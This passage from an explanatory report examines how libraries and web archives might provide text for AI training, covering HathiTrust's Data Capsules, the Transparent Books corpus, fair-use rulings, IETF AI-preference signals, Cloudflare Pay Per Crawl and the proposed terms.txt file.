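Another way to reassure owners is to let researchers work on the text without taking it away. The best-developed example is the HathiTrust Research Center, which the University of Illinois and Indiana University have run with HathiTrust since 2011. At first, researchers could mine only out-of-copyright books. HathiTrust (2018) later extended the service to its whole collection, then 16.7 million volumes.

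HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) defines "non-consumptive" research as running software over a book without reading or displaying enough of it to replace the book. Under the policy, a researcher who wants to use protected volumes receives a Data Capsule, a virtual computer inside the center's secure system. The researcher can install software there, run it on the text, and look up particular passages to check a result, but may not use the capsule to read books.

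The researcher has to request an export to take anything out, and staff or software review it before release. The center accepts word counts, lists of names, topics that software has found in the text, and short phrases. It also accepts a chosen word with a little text on either side, as long as nobody could piece the excerpts together into a substantial part of a book. It can refuse all or part of an export.

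Exports must also be in a form that people can read. The policy does not mention language models, but the center would probably refuse to release one, because no reviewer could tell from its millions or billions of numbers whether it can recite a chapter.

HathiTrust has decided to stop funding the HathiTrust Research Center at the end of 2026. The center's *2026 HTRC Transition Guide* told users that Data Capsules would end after 30 September. HathiTrust's *HTRC Transition FAQ* describes the capsules as the only way to analyse its copyrighted books by computer, and explains that many member libraries had rarely used the center's services. HathiTrust wanted to spend the money on tools that would help more readers. The service therefore had problems with cost and demand, and an archive that copied it would face the same ones. Researchers who sign an agreement can still request text files of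 out-of-copyright books, as Penn Libraries (2026) told its users in September.

The center's rules would need changing for web pages. They protect each "individual volume", and a few short excerpts reveal very little of a 300-page novel. But three 30-word excerpts would reveal nearly a third of a 300-word local news story, so an archive would have to allow shorter excerpts or none. France already applies a stricter version of this arrangement to its deposited web pages.

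Under such rules the lab could count how often each paper reported on its council and publish the figures, but the language model would have to stay inside the center. The company would get no access, because the center serves only non-profit research and education. The newspaper's 2025 block would have no direct effect, although an archive that wanted to keep publishers' goodwill might exclude blocked sites.

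### A shared corpus from library collections

Labs need the text itself, not just word counts, to train and publish models, and several American libraries want to supply it. The plan began with books. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) explored the idea of a shared collection of digitised books after workshops with AI developers, lawyers and librarians. Staff from the Internet Archive and HathiTrust took part.

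Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work read widely, then planned such a collection with Northeastern University. According to Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026), participants in the project's 2025 workshops consistently asked for bulk access for academic and nonprofit researchers, with a simpler search service for students and the public. The project advised against building anything from scratch and named HathiTrust as a natural host.

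In August 2026 the Mellon Foundation gave HathiTrust $5 million over five years to put the plan into practice under the name Transparent Books. Authors Alliance (2026) is leading the work on policy, and Northeastern is building tools for search and mining. The collection now holds more than 19 million volumes. According to the press release reproduced in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026), the project will provide text in bulk for "academic and noncommercial" uses, including the training of specialised language models. That goes beyond what the Data Capsules offered. The grant is $1 million a year, about a quarter of what Norway pays for newspapers alone, so the project could not afford to license much.

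Authors Alliance relies instead on fair use, citing the rulings for HathiTrust and Google and the 2025 decisions that favoured Anthropic and Meta on training. It treats the trial court's ruling against Ross as a case about a product that competed with the original. The appeals court upheld that ruling five months after the report came out. Academic book publishers could use the appeals court's reasoning about lost licence fees against a university if they were already selling training licences to universities. Authors Alliance recommends extra care where a researcher's results may end up in commercial products, and where old contracts limit what libraries can do with their scans.

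Those contracts restrict even books that are out of copyright. COMMUNIA estimates that European libraries hold at least two million digitised public-domain books that only the scanning company may use for AI training. When OpenAI approached Boston Public Library, the library avoided this restriction by insisting that anything it digitised would be available to everyone, according to Newsday.

Harvard's library took the safest course on copyright in June 2025, when it released nearly a million public-domain books for AI training. Companies can use them as freely as universities can. A public-domain collection of web pages would be very small, because little of the web is out of copyright.

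A shared corpus of web captures would also have a weaker legal foundation than one made of books, because libraries bought the books but web archives never bought the pages. Authors Alliance's *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* (2025) shows that the organization chose to start with books, though the word "initial" allows for other material later.

If Transparent Books extended to web pages, a lab could apply for the million articles and train its model on them, but the company could not. The newspaper could not prevent this just by refusing, because fair use needs no permission. Publishers would probably dislike this most about the plan, however carefully the libraries check their users.

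### Signals that separate archiving from training

Proposals for technical signals start from the site owner's wishes. If robots.txt let owners set different rules for different uses, the local newspaper might have refused AI training in 2025 while still allowing web archives to copy its site.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group in January 2025 to develop web standards for AI preferences. The group is writing a vocabulary for stating what automated systems may do with a work, including training AI, and a way to attach those statements to robots.txt and to the headers that servers send with each page. It hoped to finish by September 2025. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025) reports that the final round of comments brought an unexpected response. Minutes published by the IETF (2026) show that by March 2026 the chair was telling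 members that many of the contentious terms had been removed. The version issued in September, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), is still a draft. Paul Keller, its first editor, also co-wrote the paper on a books commons.

The working group's charter excludes enforcement, so crawlers can ignore the group's signals as easily as they can ignore robots.txt. In Europe, the signals could still have legal force as rights reservations.

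*AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (2026), a separate proposal to the IETF working group that the IETF hosts but has not endorsed, lists preservation, research and scholarship among the priorities that could justify ignoring a preference. It also mentions using works to provide "more useful, reliable, or discoverable access to historical web collections". An archive could cite that passage if it used a language model to build the full-text search that the Wayback Machine lacks. Publishers may worry that an AI company would call itself a researcher to claim the same exclusion.

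Other schemes let sites charge for AI use. Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets a site add a line to robots.txt linking to a licence that lists the permitted uses and the charge for each. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, has been testing Pay Per Crawl since July 2025. A site can allow, block or charge each AI crawler, and Cloudflare collects the payments. A crawler that has not paid receives the web's standard "Payment Required" code. A year later Cloudflare began experimenting with payment when an article appears in an AI answer, because the number of pages fetched is a poor measure of their value.

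Rajarshi Chowdhury, the independent researcher who proposed *terms.txt*, wants any website to be able to do this without going through a company like Cloudflare. A site would publish a file with separate rules for five purposes: search, agents acting for users, AI training, archiving and research. In the sample file, an archive may copy everything under the articles path, while a training crawler pays a fifth of a cent per request. The file prohibits training on premium articles, which are under a separate path.

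When a crawler requests a page, it declares its purpose and signs the request with a key that identifies its operator. The server checks the signature, looks up the rule for that purpose, and delivers the page, asks for payment or refuses. It sends a signed receipt with each page it delivers, so both sides have a record of the terms. In Chowdhury's tests, these steps added at most 0.65 milliseconds to a request, though all the programs ran on one machine, without the delays of a real network.

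At the sample price, the million articles would cost the company $2,000. A crawl the size of Common Crawl's in June 2026 would cost $4.2 million if every site charged it as a training crawler. The hardest problem with sorting crawlers by purpose is that one crawler can have several. Common Crawl collects pages for both linguists and AI companies, so it could truthfully declare archiving, research or training. Cloudflare judges such a crawler by whichever of its purposes a site restricts most. Since September 2026 it has by default blocked training crawlers from pages with advertising on newly added sites, so a crawler that collects for both archives and AI developers would also be blocked from those pages unless the owner changed the setting. Cloudflare also denies its "verified" status to bots that reproduce content in full, as archives do.

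A signature proves who declared a purpose, but it doesn't prove that the declaration was honest. Chowdhury says that no protocol can control what someone does with a page after receiving it, so a ban on training depends on contract and on the site's ability to turn the crawler away next time. Signing does make it possible to hold an operator to the purpose it declared. Crawlers that refuse to sign can still fetch any page the site leaves open.

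Critics of schemes that charge machines for access fear they will close off the open web. Chowdhury replies that publishers are already closing it with robots.txt, a blunter tool. EARE's objection is more basic, since it rejects opt-outs of any kind. Onward could accept an opt-out if developers only had to check an established signal such as robots.txt.

If the newspaper replaced its 2025 block with a terms.txt file that allows access for archives and researchers and charges for training, the Internet Archive could start copying the site again, and the lab could collect current articles directly. Neither would give the lab the 2015 version of an article, and the text may have changed since then. The file governs requests to the newspaper's server, but the old capture is on the Archive's server. To apply the same terms there, the Archive would have to look up each newspaper's file, check who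 is asking and why, and collect the company's payment on the newspaper's behalf. The protocol doesn't require that. The newspaper could make it a condition of letting the Archive copy the site again, and the Archive would then have to enforce the terms against everyone who requests the paper's pages in bulk.
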